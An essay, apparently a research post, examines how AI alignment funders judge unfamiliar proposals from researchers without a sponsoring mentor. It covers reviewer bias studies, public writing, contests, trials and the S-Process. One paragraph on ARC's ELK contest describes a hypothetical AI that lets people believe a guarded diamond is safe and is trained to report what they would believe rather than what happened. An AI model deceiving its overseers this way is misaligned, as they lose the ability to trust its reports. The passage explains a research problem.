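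References can support an agenda that the fund manager doesn't understand, if respected people have assessed it and vouch for it. But Kosoy already had a long record and an earlier LTFF grant of a similar size, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, was paying the other half of her stipend. Her grant shows how an unfamiliar agenda can keep going, but it is little evidence of how one finds its first supporter. Both cases also come from a list of successful applicants, which doesn't show how many similar people the fund rejected.

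### How reviewers score novel proposals

The best experiment on this question comes from medicine. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped a leading American medical school run a competition for ideas about endocrine disease, which they describe in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). The competition attracted 150 short proposals, each by a single author. The team recruited 142 accomplished researchers, some who worked on the disease and some who didn't, and randomly gave each 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals, authors didn't know who their reviewers were, and reviewers never met to discuss the proposals.

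To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues then checked what share of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for the author's record and proposal features such as length, they estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, about one standard deviation of all the scores. The lower scores were mainly among the most novel fifth. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

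Reviewers were also harsher on work closer to their own expertise, with the closest reviewer scoring roughly a point lower than the most distant. This seems to contradict Li, who found that NIH reviewers favoured their own area. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them in committee. A mentor writing a reference also knows who the applicant is, so a mentor's generosity is probably closer to that of the NIH reviewers.

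The results don't fit the worked example neatly. If unfamiliar work simply made judgements noisier, reviewers should have disagreed more about novel proposals, but they didn't. This is weaker evidence against the example than it looks, because cautious reviewers may already pull their scores towards the average when unsure. If reviewers in the worked example did this, the standard deviation of their scores for a single proposal would be 4.0 for familiar work and 4.6 for unfamiliar work, a difference that would be easy to miss even though the underlying error is three times as large.

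Noise alone should not explain the lower average, because it would make reviewers underrate good novel proposals and overrate bad ones, leaving the average unchanged. Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers misread novel work because they apply their existing knowledge to cases it doesn't fit. If so, originators would face a penalty on top of the one in the worked example, and consulting more reviewers wouldn't remove it, because they would all err in the same direction. But Boudreau and colleagues couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

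Other studies suggest the same. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a study in which scientists with a record of novel work received lower ratings and fewer awards from a Swiss funding programme. It suggests that reviewers pay too much attention to feasibility and possible pitfalls. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018) argues that judging significance or originality leaves reviewers more room for favouritism than judging validity. It quotes a reviewer who saw excellence in a project on food, "possibly because I see resonance with my own life". Alignment funders must rely heavily on judging significance because applicants often have no results to check.

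Unlike Boudreau's reviewers, an alignment funder knows who the applicants are, can talk to them, and can ask several people about an idea. It may also want unusual proposals. The experiment is good evidence that capable experts can mark down very novel plans even when they don't know the author, but it can't show how large the effect would be at a fund whose managers are looking for neglected ideas.

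### Working in the shadow of a leading researcher

Reviewers can only mark down proposals that people submit. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a research area when its leading scientist dies. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compares 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked against 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived.

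After a scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years the gain made up for the loss. NIH grants followed the same pattern. The extra papers were disproportionately highly cited, with the number in the most cited 1 per cent rising by about 38 per cent and no increase in the least cited quarter.

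Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on other literature and mostly didn't build on the dead scientist's papers. Azoulay and colleagues looked for signs that the eminent scientists had kept outsiders out by controlling money or journals. Only three of the 452 scientists had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and only three had edited a journal. It seems more likely that outsiders had not wanted to compete with them. The effect was strongest where the scientist had been especially distinguished, although this evidence is only correlational. Outsiders also seemed to find it harder to enter when the scientist's collaborators controlled access to funding or publication.

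If something similar happens in alignment, a funder that removed all favouritism from its decisions would still miss the people who chose not to challenge a well-known researcher. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields organised differently from the life sciences. Their study also concerns only people who might bring a different approach to a question someone else dominates. An originator whose question nobody else is studying has no leading researcher to fear, and may have more trouble finding anyone interested.

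### What happens to people who leave their mentor's topic

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) used records of who trained whom in science and matched similar protégés with one another. Good mentorship was associated with a two- to fourfold increase in a protégé's chance of winning a prize, entering the National Academy of Sciences or becoming a star in their field. The most successful protégés studied original topics rather than their mentors' topics, and wrote no more than a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. This may reassure funders who worry that a former student who drops the mentor's agenda is wasting their training.

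Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that protégés need to take what they have learned from a mentor and "do something that breaks new ground". This gives alignment funders a reason to value a mentor's opinion of a researcher even when the researcher proposes something the mentor would never work on.

Ma and colleagues can't show that leaving a mentor's topic causes success, because more talented people may be both more likely to leave and better able to get funding when they do. The study also measures success over whole careers, whereas an independent alignment researcher might apply for a grant weeks after a fellowship ends. The results would be consistent with a researcher spending a year on a mentor's agenda before leaving it.

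Two other studies complicate the advice. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* found that biomedical trainees were more likely to get an independent research post if their graduate and postdoctoral mentors had different expertise, presumably because the trainees could combine the two. But among trainees who got a post, those whose papers resembled their graduate mentor's went on to train more researchers. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, examined more than 95,000 scientists, mainly in mathematics and related fields. Those whose supervisors had diverse expertise were more likely to supervise many students later, and also more likely to supervise none. Wuestman and colleagues describe such training as a high-risk, high-gain strategy, so a funder seeking rare successes should want applicants with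 this background, while a cautious one might avoid them.

### Are unfamiliar proposals just weaker?

Defenders of references can reply that most agendas without a leader lack one for good reason. Experienced people may have considered the idea and dropped it, or it may not be new, as with the academic whose supposedly original research turned out to be common in a neighbouring field. A contributor to the discussion of the *Interviews* made a similar point about newcomers who are told to think for themselves, saying that most people's ideas are "surprisingly unsurprising". But the same contributor worried that a newcomer who only does what a senior researcher suggests can't help invent a better approach.

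If the reply is right, a funder should be even more cautious than in the worked example. Suppose unfamiliar proposals have an average quality of 40 instead of 50, and their references are as vague as before. An originator would then need a reference score of 105 to reach the bar, and someone whose true quality is 70 would get that score about 1 per cent of the time. With a precise reference, the same person would reach the bar 84 per cent of the time. A low average therefore shuts out almost all excellent people whose references are vague, but does little harm to those with precise references.

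Some evidence suggests that reviewers do recognise ambitious work. Nintil, a blog that examines research on science funding, quotes a study of NIH grants in which those with better review scores tended to produce higher-impact results. The study concluded that the NIH probably doesn't systematically reject proposals with great potential. But it covered only grants the NIH had funded, so it had no data on what became of rejected proposals.

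### What data would settle the question

The LTFF's public lists can show how many grants extended an existing agenda, but not whether the fund was biased, because it might have received few other applications, or few good ones. A researcher testing for bias would also need the rejected applications, and would need to know who gave references for each application and whether the proposal fell within a referee's own agenda. Independent readers who didn't know the decisions could rate how familiar each proposal was. If a fund accepted 20 per cent of familiar proposals and 10 per cent of equally good unfamiliar ones, the researcher would need about 200 of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A single small fund might take years to receive that many unfamiliar proposals.

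It is difficult to judge whether students and originators are equally good. Comparing those who only just cleared the bar is fairer than comparing the average results of everyone who got a grant. If originators near the bar do better work than students near it, the funder has been asking too much of originators. The averages could point in the wrong direction. In the worked example, funded students have an average quality of 64.5 and funded originators 62.2, which makes the funder look too lenient with originators, even though the two groups started out equal and the best originators rarely got through.

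Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the reference from the other advantages of having a well-known mentor. *Does peer review choose the best science?* points out that if elite institutions produce more highly cited research, a funder could appear to choose well by ranking applicants by institution, without reading any proposals. An alignment fund could do the same by supporting everyone from a few mentors' groups. If it judged results by citations after two years, it would also favour crowded areas, where more people can cite the work.

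None of these records would include people who changed their plans before applying. A fellowship programme could ask newcomers at the start what they would work on if money were guaranteed, hide the answers from mentors and funders, and compare them a year later with the newcomers' funding proposals. It would also have to ask those who changed direction why they did, since some would have learned that their first idea was bad.

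## How researchers without a sponsor show what they can do

A researcher who won't give up their own agenda for a mentor's has to give funders something other than the mentor's endorsement to judge. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), John Wentworth summarised Habryka's view of how people got alignment grants from the LTFF. Some had a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted. A few wrote an application that clearly showed they understood the alignment problem and had a serious plan. Others had already shown this in public, typically in posts and comments on the online forum LessWrong. Wentworth expected public writing to be the main route for newcomers.

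### Public writing

Wentworth had taken this route himself. He left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things over the next year, and got his first LTFF grant in late 2019. His later applications took only about a day each, because he had already explained his ideas in public.

Habryka (2019), in *Payout Date*, cited Wentworth's posts and the positive comments they drew from several leading researchers as one of the main reasons for that first grant of $30,000. But Wentworth already had referees by then. He had attended a summer programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where researchers were excited by the directions he proposed, and several alignment researchers had given him strong testimonials. His topic was also close to MIRI's own interests.

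In 2021 Wentworth received $35,000 to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that AI systems will tend to learn many of the same concepts as humans because those concepts reflect real features of the world. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *May 2021* (2021), four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave a lower score and one didn't score it. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, found the project exciting but would have supported Wentworth regardless, because he thought researchers who had done good work deserved "a sort of tenure". He added that he and two other researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, thought highly of Wentworth's work.

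Hubinger had formed his opinion partly from Wentworth's posts, so it is hard to say how much of the case rested on writing and how much on endorsement. Public writing lets established researchers judge people they have never supervised, and some of those researchers may then become referees.

An outsider can also become a sponsor quite quickly. The December 2021 write-ups in *Long-Term Future Fund* include $50,000 for Wentworth to spend six months on general research, paid by a private funder on the LTFF's recommendation. They also include $45,000 for Aysajan Eziz to work as Wentworth's apprentice for nine months. Habryka had little information about Eziz but was excited about more people working with Wentworth.

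Writing for strangers takes a lot of time. The LTFF applicant without references in the 2019 discussion also had no public posts when the fund first turned them down. They had since started posting, mainly to get feedback, and were about to apply again. But they described themselves as a slow writer who found it laborious to fill in the background, check earlier work and anticipate objections before publishing.

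A good post may also go unread. Wentworth warned that experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising, and advised newcomers to message people and ask for feedback. A funder who finds a post with no comments can't tell whether researchers disliked it or never opened it.

Researchers who propose their own ideas also risk repeating earlier work, because many ideas that seem new to a newcomer aren't. Wentworth advised drawing on knowledge that others in the field lack, as he had done with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. He thought that someone with ordinary programming experience and a little machine learning should still write up their idea, but shouldn't be surprised if somebody has already tried it.

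Wentworth also wrote at a good time to apply. He described a fund that usually decided within a month and complained of having too few good projects. In late 2021 the LTFF accepted 54 per cent of the applications it fully reviewed, more than twice its rate in 2023–24. Clear public writing would still have helped an applicant in 2023, but many more people who wrote well would have been turned down.

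### Contests judged on the answer

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then a two-person organisation, offered prizes for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows. ARC's example was an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. If a thief tampers with the camera, the people watching may think the diamond is safe even though the system has the information to correct them. Training the system to give answers people approve of could teach it to describe what they would believe rather than what happened.

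ARC did not require references from entrants to the contest described in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Entrants had to suggest a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had already described. Anyone whose method forced ARC to think of a new counterexample would win at least $5,000, and an especially promising new idea could win $50,000. Entrants could also send in a rough outline and ask whether they were on the right track.

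ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them (about 16 per cent) prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Another 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000, and nobody won $50,000. A prize was decent evidence that someone could understand a difficult problem and say something useful about it. It was weaker evidence that they could work independently, because ARC had chosen the problem and laid out how to attack it. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered.

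Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. That is a good reason to hold a contest, but such a contest favours people who can contribute to the organiser's agenda, as a fellowship does. A researcher with their own direction might therefore win a prize and still have to convince funders that the direction is worth pursuing.

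Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, also entered. In ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the organisers said they would have awarded him $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. His result suggests that someone who wasn't a full-time alignment researcher could do well. But he had reviewed a draft of ARC's report on the problem and asked its authors many questions, an advantage a stranger wouldn't have had.

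Losing was much less informative than winning, so a funder who treated an unsuccessful entry as a bad sign would be reading too much into it. ARC said that some entries without a prize contained interesting ideas, that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, and that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest. It didn't have time to correct its mistakes.

Contests are also a poor way to earn a living. ARC paid out $274,000, an average of about $1,400 per proposal, including those that won nothing. Karnofsky warned that almost anyone would find the contest time-consuming and difficult, and that many people would lack the background to follow it. One participant in the first round reported spending a lot of time on ideas that seemed unproductive, though they had learned some basic machine learning.

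The LTFF then paid for a retreat where the winners could discuss their work and meet professional alignment researchers. Bergal and colleagues give the cost as $54,543 in the write-up and $72,000 in the report's highlights. Bergal reasoned that the winners were presumably much more likely than most people to contribute to the field, and that retreats had a strong record of getting people more involved. An outsider may have gained more from meeting researchers who already knew they had done well than from the prize money. Checking Bergal's assumption about the winners would require comparing their later work with that of entrants who narrowly missed a prize.

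John Maxwell, another contributor to *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, proposed a tournament in which one team suggests a safety method, another tries to break it, and the strongest players on each side advance. The interviewer liked the idea but pointed out that the judges might need to be quite senior, and senior researchers have little time. Someone at ARC had to assess all 197 proposals. With a contest, a funder doesn't need to ask for references, but the organiser still needs experts who can recognise a good answer.

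### Small trials, paid and unpaid

A trial gives the funder a result from the applicant's own project. In late 2021 the LTFF gave $14,125 to a researcher known by the pseudonym Gurkenglas for three months of work on a tool to show what the parts of a neural network do. Adam Gleave, the manager who evaluated the grant, thought the approach was novel and somewhat speculative, but interesting enough to fund, and to renew if the results looked promising. His write-up doesn't mention any references.

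Earlier that year the fund had given $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, who wanted to study how altruism evolved in humans and what this might teach alignment researchers. The managers hardly knew him, and he had little record in AI safety. Hubinger found the proposal exciting, was impressed when they talked, and knew the person Carauleanu would be working with. The small size of the grant lowered the bar only slightly, because Hubinger didn't think money was the main constraint on the field at the time. The size probably would have mattered more in 2023.

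Funders can rely less on references when earlier grants have served as trials. In 2019, Habryka recommended $40,000 for Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher on AI forecasting, citing positive testimonials as well as promising drafts. When she received $80,401 in 2021, the manager responsible supported her mainly because of what she had produced with the earlier grants.

As a made-up example, suppose a fund gives 100 applicants without sponsors $15,000 each for three months, and ten of them are excellent. Excellent researchers produce a convincing result 70 per cent of the time, and the others do so 10 per cent of the time. The fund would see 16 convincing results, seven of them from excellent researchers, and would miss the other three excellent researchers. If it chose someone with a convincing result for a longer grant, its chance of choosing an excellent researcher would rise from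 10 to 44 per cent. The trial would cost about $214,000 for each excellent researcher it found. It might work less well for very unfamiliar projects, because three months is often too short to show that a new direction works.

If no funder will pay for a trial, the applicant has to do the work unpaid. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at 23 of the fund's early grants and judged that 11 had done as well as expected or better. Six had fallen short, and he found very little information about the other six. Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Sempere thought this suggested a model in which people work for free, show that they can do the work, and later get paid, though he noted that this has trade-offs.

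His method may have exaggerated the difference. He relied mainly on quick internet searches, which favour people who publish online, and those people may also have the most visible past work. When he followed up some of the grants he couldn't find much about, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Anyone using a trial to win further funding should put the result where strangers will see it, even if it is negative.

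### Workshops, conferences and collaborators

Daniel Demski, who received $30,000 from the LTFF in the same round as Wentworth, also gained supporters at MIRI's summer programme. He had attended it twice, along with a similar programme on AI. Habryka contacted several researchers who were excited about the directions Demski had developed there, and people who had worked with Demski at MIRI gave him good testimonials. A workshop can show several established researchers how a newcomer thinks within a few weeks, without any of them having to become a mentor.

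Researchers without a sponsor first have to gain access to private research discussions. In the 2019 discussion of the LTFF's grants, a reader asked why so few grantees had an online presence. One person argued that people who attended private research retreats or visited places like MIRI were, on average, stronger than those who only posted online. The reader replied that there was no easy way to join those private discussions. They hadn't been invited to some workshops, weren't eligible for others, and found some too expensive to justify the trip.

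Academic workshops are more open, since anyone can submit a paper. In 2026 an independent researcher described getting a first AI security paper, written with one independent collaborator, into a workshop. The work took about eight months, roughly half of it spent on writing and submission. Around a dozen of the researcher's friends had taken courses with BlueDot Impact. Very few had published technical safety work since then, and many had applied to selective fellowships such as MATS, but none had got in.

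The researcher guessed that explaining ideas to a committed collaborator provides about 80 per cent of the correction a mentor would give. That seems high for someone entering an unfamiliar field, because two beginners can easily share a mistake. But reviewers who knew the subject gave the pair detailed criticism, and having a paper accepted let them meet others working on similar questions. The researcher also recommended emailing people who had written relevant papers to propose a simple extension, and thought less famous ones would be more likely to help. This could lead to someone who can vouch for the newcomer, although the newcomer would again be working on an established researcher's problem.

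Collaboration can also reassure a funder that the applicant won't be isolated. Adam Shimi had a doctorate in another area of computer science when the LTFF gave him $60,000 for a year of alignment research. Gleave, who evaluated the application, said he set a fairly high bar for long periods of independent work because it is hard to be productive alone. He was encouraged by Shimi's research experience, by a literature review Shimi had published online, and by the hour a week Hubinger was spending informally mentoring him. Hubinger took no part in the vote.

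Group projects are less reliable evidence about any one member. Hepburn warned in the *Interviews* against judging people too much on how they did at AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work in teams. Participants often join a project that wasn't their idea or that was unlikely to succeed, and a strong researcher may be the only good person in a weak group. Applicants can help by stating exactly what they did. One applicant's application said only that they belonged to a group, and Hepburn learned by talking to them that they had founded it.

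### When anyone can produce a polished post

AI tools can now help somebody write a fluent research proposal without understanding it very well. No funder seems to have published figures on how this affects its decisions, but good prose, code and routine experiments must all be weaker evidence of ability than they were when Wentworth started posting. When the bar is high, posts that are hard to interpret will hurt the strongest newcomers most, as vague references do. Someone whose best posts date from 2020 has an advantage that a newcomer can't acquire.

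The change should help some applicants, including slow writers, like the LTFF applicant without references, and people who have good ideas but write poor English. Habryka never wanted especially polished applications. According to Wentworth, Habryka wished people would write as if they were emailing him about their plans.

AI tools can also mislead the applicant. The researcher with the workshop paper found that language models reinforced flawed premises and wasted a lot of time, so they urged others to work with another person.

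A funder can check understanding by talking to the applicant, as Hubinger did with Carauleanu. It is difficult to use generated text to prepare for half an hour of questions about why a method might fail or what the applicant tried first. Public replies to specific objections are also useful, particularly if the applicant changed their mind. But conversations take up managers' scarce time, which references help save, so managers will probably offer them only to applicants who already look promising on paper.

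### Savings, free time and geography

All these routes favour people who can afford to work before anyone pays them. Wentworth doesn't explain what he lived on between leaving his job and receiving his first grant. An anonymous contributor to the *Interviews* said Wentworth had worked in finance and didn't need to justify his projects to others. This is second-hand, however, and the interviewer noted that Wentworth did apply for grants. Wentworth thought someone with his background who knew from the start that they wanted to enter the field would need only a few months.

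Richard, a former alignment researcher, estimated in *I’m leaving AI alignment* that he needed $5,000 a month. At that rate, a year without income costs $60,000, twice Wentworth's first grant. Three months costs $15,000, which many recent graduates don't have.

Free time can replace savings for people with the right job. One person who replied to Wentworth's guide had blogged about alignment for about a year while working full time and raising children. The LTFF rejected their application but told them what was missing. Somebody forwarded the application to others, and a different funder offered a grant a few months later. The researcher never had a gap in employment, but said that such intense hobbies are exhausting and that some jobs leave no energy for them.

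Researchers who live outside the main research centres face other difficulties. In the *Interviews*, Shimi proposed a European centre that could assess people outside the social circles of the United States and Britain, because he thought personal recommendations mattered so much to funders. Moving to an existing hub requires a visa. He said that in France, grant income complicates people's taxes and renting a home without an employment contract can be difficult. He also thought initial funding for AI research was easy to get, which seems to contradict his point about recommendations unless he meant easy for people who had them.

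Formal eligibility has been much less of a barrier. The Long-Term Future Fund invited individuals anywhere in the world to apply to its first round of 2025, and listed independent researchers among those it frequently funded. Slow decisions may matter more. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin recognises that people who wait too long for an answer may choose a PhD or a safer job instead. The new fund aims to reply quickly, but expects to be slower in its first few months. Lundin also argues that the field already has many programmes for developing people and needs more help for founders, so a researcher who only wants time to think might do less well with this fund than someone starting an organisation.

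The objection about savings is a good reason for funders to pay for trials earlier and to consider what applicants gave up to produce their work. A thoughtful post that someone wrote at weekends may be better evidence of their ability than a longer series by someone with a free year. But the objection doesn't justify ignoring public work, because funders would then have to rely even more on references, which are also easier to get for people with the right contacts.

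The success stories make these routes look safer than they are. ARC published the number of proposals that won nothing, but nobody keeps a similar count of people who wrote for a year and never got a grant. Richard had nine months of funding in 2019 thanks to Paul Christiano, a leading researcher who later founded ARC. But the LTFF and another fund then rejected his applications, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely, so he left the field. Another reader of Wentworth's guide worried that its enthusiasm would tempt people without a financial safety net to quit their jobs, and suggested that they decide in advance how long to try and what income they would need by then to carry on.

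## Funding systems in which one evaluator can back an unfamiliar project

A researcher who has posted good work or finished a successful trial still has to convince whoever controls the money. At a fund that averages its managers' scores, one manager's enthusiasm may not be enough to get a project funded. The LTFF leaned towards projects that excited one manager, but this was only a rule of thumb, and any manager could veto a grant. Some other funders divide the money between evaluators, so that each can support projects the others don't like.

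### One enthusiast against an average

Suppose three evaluators, A, B and C, score projects from 1 to 10 and have $300,000 to give away. An unfamiliar project needs $50,000. A thinks it is the best application of the year and scores it 10, while B and C see no value in it and score it 1. All three give 7 to a familiar project that needs $150,000, and 5 to each of three ordinary projects that need $50,000 apiece.

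A committee that funds the projects with the highest average scores will run out of money after funding the familiar project and the three ordinary ones, so the unfamiliar project, which averages 4, will get nothing.

Now suppose each evaluator has $100,000 to direct alone, and they share the cost of anything they all want. Each pays a third of the cost of the familiar project and has $50,000 left. A spends that on the unfamiliar project, while B and C pool theirs to fund two of the ordinary projects.

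| Project | Scores (A, B, C) | Average | Committee pays | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar ($150,000) | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Three ordinary ($50,000 each) | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | $150,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Unfamiliar ($50,000) | 10, 1, 1 | 4 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 | $0 |

The unfamiliar project replaces an ordinary one that every evaluator mildly liked. Evaluators B and C still think the unfamiliar project is a waste of money, but A can back it without their agreement.

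### How the S-Process divides the money

The S-Process turns this idea into software. The S stands for simulation, because evaluators and funders can try out many ways of delegating the money before they commit to one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that the method generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited to fund over those that every evaluator is excited to fund. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in summer 2026, runs a version that works like this:

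1. Each evaluator writes a funding order, which sets out how they would distribute money if they were the only funder. It shows which project should get the first dollars, and at what point further money would do more good elsewhere.
2. Each funder writes a similar order for the evaluators. A funder might give money to Alice until her next recommendation looks no better than Bob's, and then support both. Funders can also choose projects directly.
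3. When several people want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one wants to give up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 and the second pays the remaining $50,000.
4. Funders look at the resulting grants and can change their budgets or their choice of evaluators. If one does, the others get a chance to respond. The round ends when every funder has approved their own grants.

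Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round run by the same organisation, described the sharing as a series of refunds. The software first spends each evaluator's budget as if nobody else were taking part. If four evaluators each give $1,000 to an organisation that needs only $1,000, each gets $750 back. They spend the refunds on the next projects in their order of priority, and the software repeats the process until almost nothing is left to refund.

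Sharing helps unfamiliar projects indirectly. A has to pay the full price of a project that nobody else wants, but can afford to because B and C are covering two thirds of the familiar one. Sharing also gives A an incentive to leave the familiar project off the list, because B and C would then pay for all of it and A would have another $50,000 for unusual projects. By default, all evaluators and funders on Lightcone Commons can see each other's funding orders, so they may notice if someone does this.

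Evaluators and funders in Lightcone Commons cannot block one another's grants. Lightcone Commons can refuse to handle a payment through its own charity or company, but the funder can then pay the recipient directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund let evaluators object to a grant without stopping it, by marking the grant with an asterisk for each evaluator who wanted to disown it publicly. No evaluator did so in the second half of 2023.

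### What the funder sees

A funder who delegates must trust the evaluator, but may know nothing about the project. Lightcone Commons suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about ten hours reading evaluations and watching recorded debates. A funder who wants to choose projects directly should expect to spend about 50 hours.

Evaluators need sponsors too, since they can join only if a funder brings them in or Habryka selects them. The first group included Habryka, Parikh, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They disagree about many things, but most had been prominent in the same community for years. Habryka warned that evaluators who use pseudonyms are less likely to attract money from new funders, because it is hard to find out about them.

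A few donors also have much more influence than the rest. Tentative commitments for the first round came to about $24 million, roughly $15 million of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz. An evaluator whom neither of them trusted would have been competing for the other $9 million. Nobody can veto A's unfamiliar project, but a funder who dislikes it can move money from A to B before the round closes, so A needs a funder willing to pay for some projects that look odd.

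Evaluators normally receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, so the fee doesn't encourage small grants. Someone directing $1 million earns $20,000 whether they choose two large organisations or 25 researchers who need $40,000 each, but investigating the 25 researchers properly would probably take much longer.

### When the enthusiast is wrong

The evaluator who rates a project highest may be the one who overestimates it most. Suppose an ordinary project has a true quality of 50, and each evaluator's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. A single evaluator will rate it 65 or higher about 7 per cent of the time. If ten evaluators make independent errors, the chance that at least one of them rates it that high is about 50 per cent.

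An excellent project of quality 70 gains less from having more evaluators. Its chance of at least one rating of 65 or higher rises from 69 per cent with one evaluator to almost 100 per cent with ten. The excellent project is ten times as likely as the ordinary one to find a supporter when there is one evaluator, but only twice as likely when there are ten. Limited budgets reduce this problem, since evaluators can't fund everything they rate 65 or higher. In a small community, evaluators' errors probably aren't independent, which makes it less likely that any of them will overrate an ordinary project, but also less likely that one will spot a good project the others have missed.

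How often A needs to be right depends on how much a success is worth. In the example with A, B and C, the unfamiliar project displaced an ordinary one worth 5. If the unfamiliar project is worth 10 when A is right and 1 when A is wrong, A needs to be right more than 44 per cent of the time for the swap to be worthwhile. If a success is worth 50, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent. Funders who expect most of their impact to come from a few grants should therefore accept that evaluators' enthusiasm will often be mistaken. This assumes that failures are harmless. If a failed project can do serious damage, giving more people the power to approve it alone makes that damage more likely.

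Braun (2026) wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives discourage ambitious safety research, and praised people who had taken risks on directions that didn't work out. A reader replied that it mattered whether a direction had looked worthwhile at the time. The reader thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because its researchers could have done something more useful. An evaluator who funds a project that cannot succeed can waste a good researcher's year as well as the donor's money.

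### Getting an evaluator to notice

An evaluator can't back an application they haven't read. Lightcone Commons expects thousands of applications and tells new evaluators to plan for at least 40 to 50 hours of work at the start. An evaluator who split 45 hours equally among 1,000 applications would have less than three minutes for each.

Evaluators don't have to read every application, so the order in which they read them matters. A screening team reads each application first. Evaluators then see several one-to-five-star ratings from Lightcone staff, subject labels, and a score from Pangram, a tool that estimates whether AI wrote the text. A commenter on the announcement asked whether the ratings would steer money towards whatever the staff liked. This could happen without anyone intending it if evaluators with little time start with the highest-rated applications. An evaluator who would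 have backed an unfamiliar project might never read it because it had only two stars.

Lightspeed Grants coped with limited time partly by relying on personal connections. It chose about five evaluators for their general reasoning ability and for networks that included applicants and referees. Evaluators could quickly check an applicant whom their friends had worked with, but applicants outside these networks had less to gain from applying there instead of to a conventional fund than one would expect from its method.

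The Survival and Flourishing Fund has relied on speculators, a smaller group chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers, to decide which applications its evaluators see. Speculators can make early grants to applicants, and the fund says that more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Evaluators can add an application themselves, but rarely do. Before applying, an independent researcher also needs an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the money on their behalf.

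Lightcone Commons has dropped the requirement for an early grant and offers fiscal sponsorship to individuals whose work counts as charitable. It also imports recent applications from the LTFF, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Evaluators may recommend people who never applied, though this mostly helps people they already know of. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* describes a themed fund whose applications also enter the main round. Location can still be a problem. Habryka said it was close to impossible to send grants to India, but he agreed to look into it after an applicant there pointed out that payment for research services faces different rules.

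The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement of the 2023 results lists 95 Lightspeed grants worth $9.62 million. About 50 have a person's name in the title, such as "Jha Agent Foundations Research" ($100,400). These total roughly $3.9 million, or 40 per cent of the money, which gives a rough idea of how much can go to individuals. Judging by the titles, about half of this $3.9 million was for technical alignment research, and the rest included campaigns, a podcast, a summit and a litigation project. The titles don't show how unfamiliar the ideas were.

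None of those 50 or so projects received money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own round, which ran at the same time with different evaluators and the same largest donor. The two rounds had similar applicants, but Lightspeed made its grants first and the other round took them into account, so some applicants may no longer have needed the money. Still, using the S-Process doesn't guarantee that individuals get funded. Eligibility rules and the evaluators' interests probably matter at least as much as the process.

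Lightcone Commons had decided its first round by mid-November 2026 and published a report on what it funded. The most useful figure for an originator would be how much money went to projects that only one evaluator ranked highly. A list of recipients can't show this, because it doesn't distinguish grants that one evaluator strongly supported from grants that every evaluator moderately liked.

### Regrantors and direct grantors

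A regrantor receives a budget from a donor and makes grants on their own judgement. Once the donor trusts the regrantor, an applicant has to convince only that one person. A regrantor who already knows the applicant's work may not need a formal proposal or a referee.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants by 22 regrantors, worth $5.1 million in total. The average grant is about $15,000, well under half the LTFF's average but enough for a short trial. The grants went to 201 projects, so some projects received more than one. But regrantors don't have to choose unknown individuals, and the larger recent grants include $200,000 to Forethought, a research organisation, and $100,000 in bridge funding for Lyptus Research.

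The 22 regrantors can specialise. One might follow mathematical approaches to alignment while another looks for unusual experiments, and neither has to explain the subject to a committee. But a researcher with an unfamiliar project has to find the right regrantor, and regrantors don't have to consider everyone who writes to them. People who meet regrantors at conferences have an advantage.

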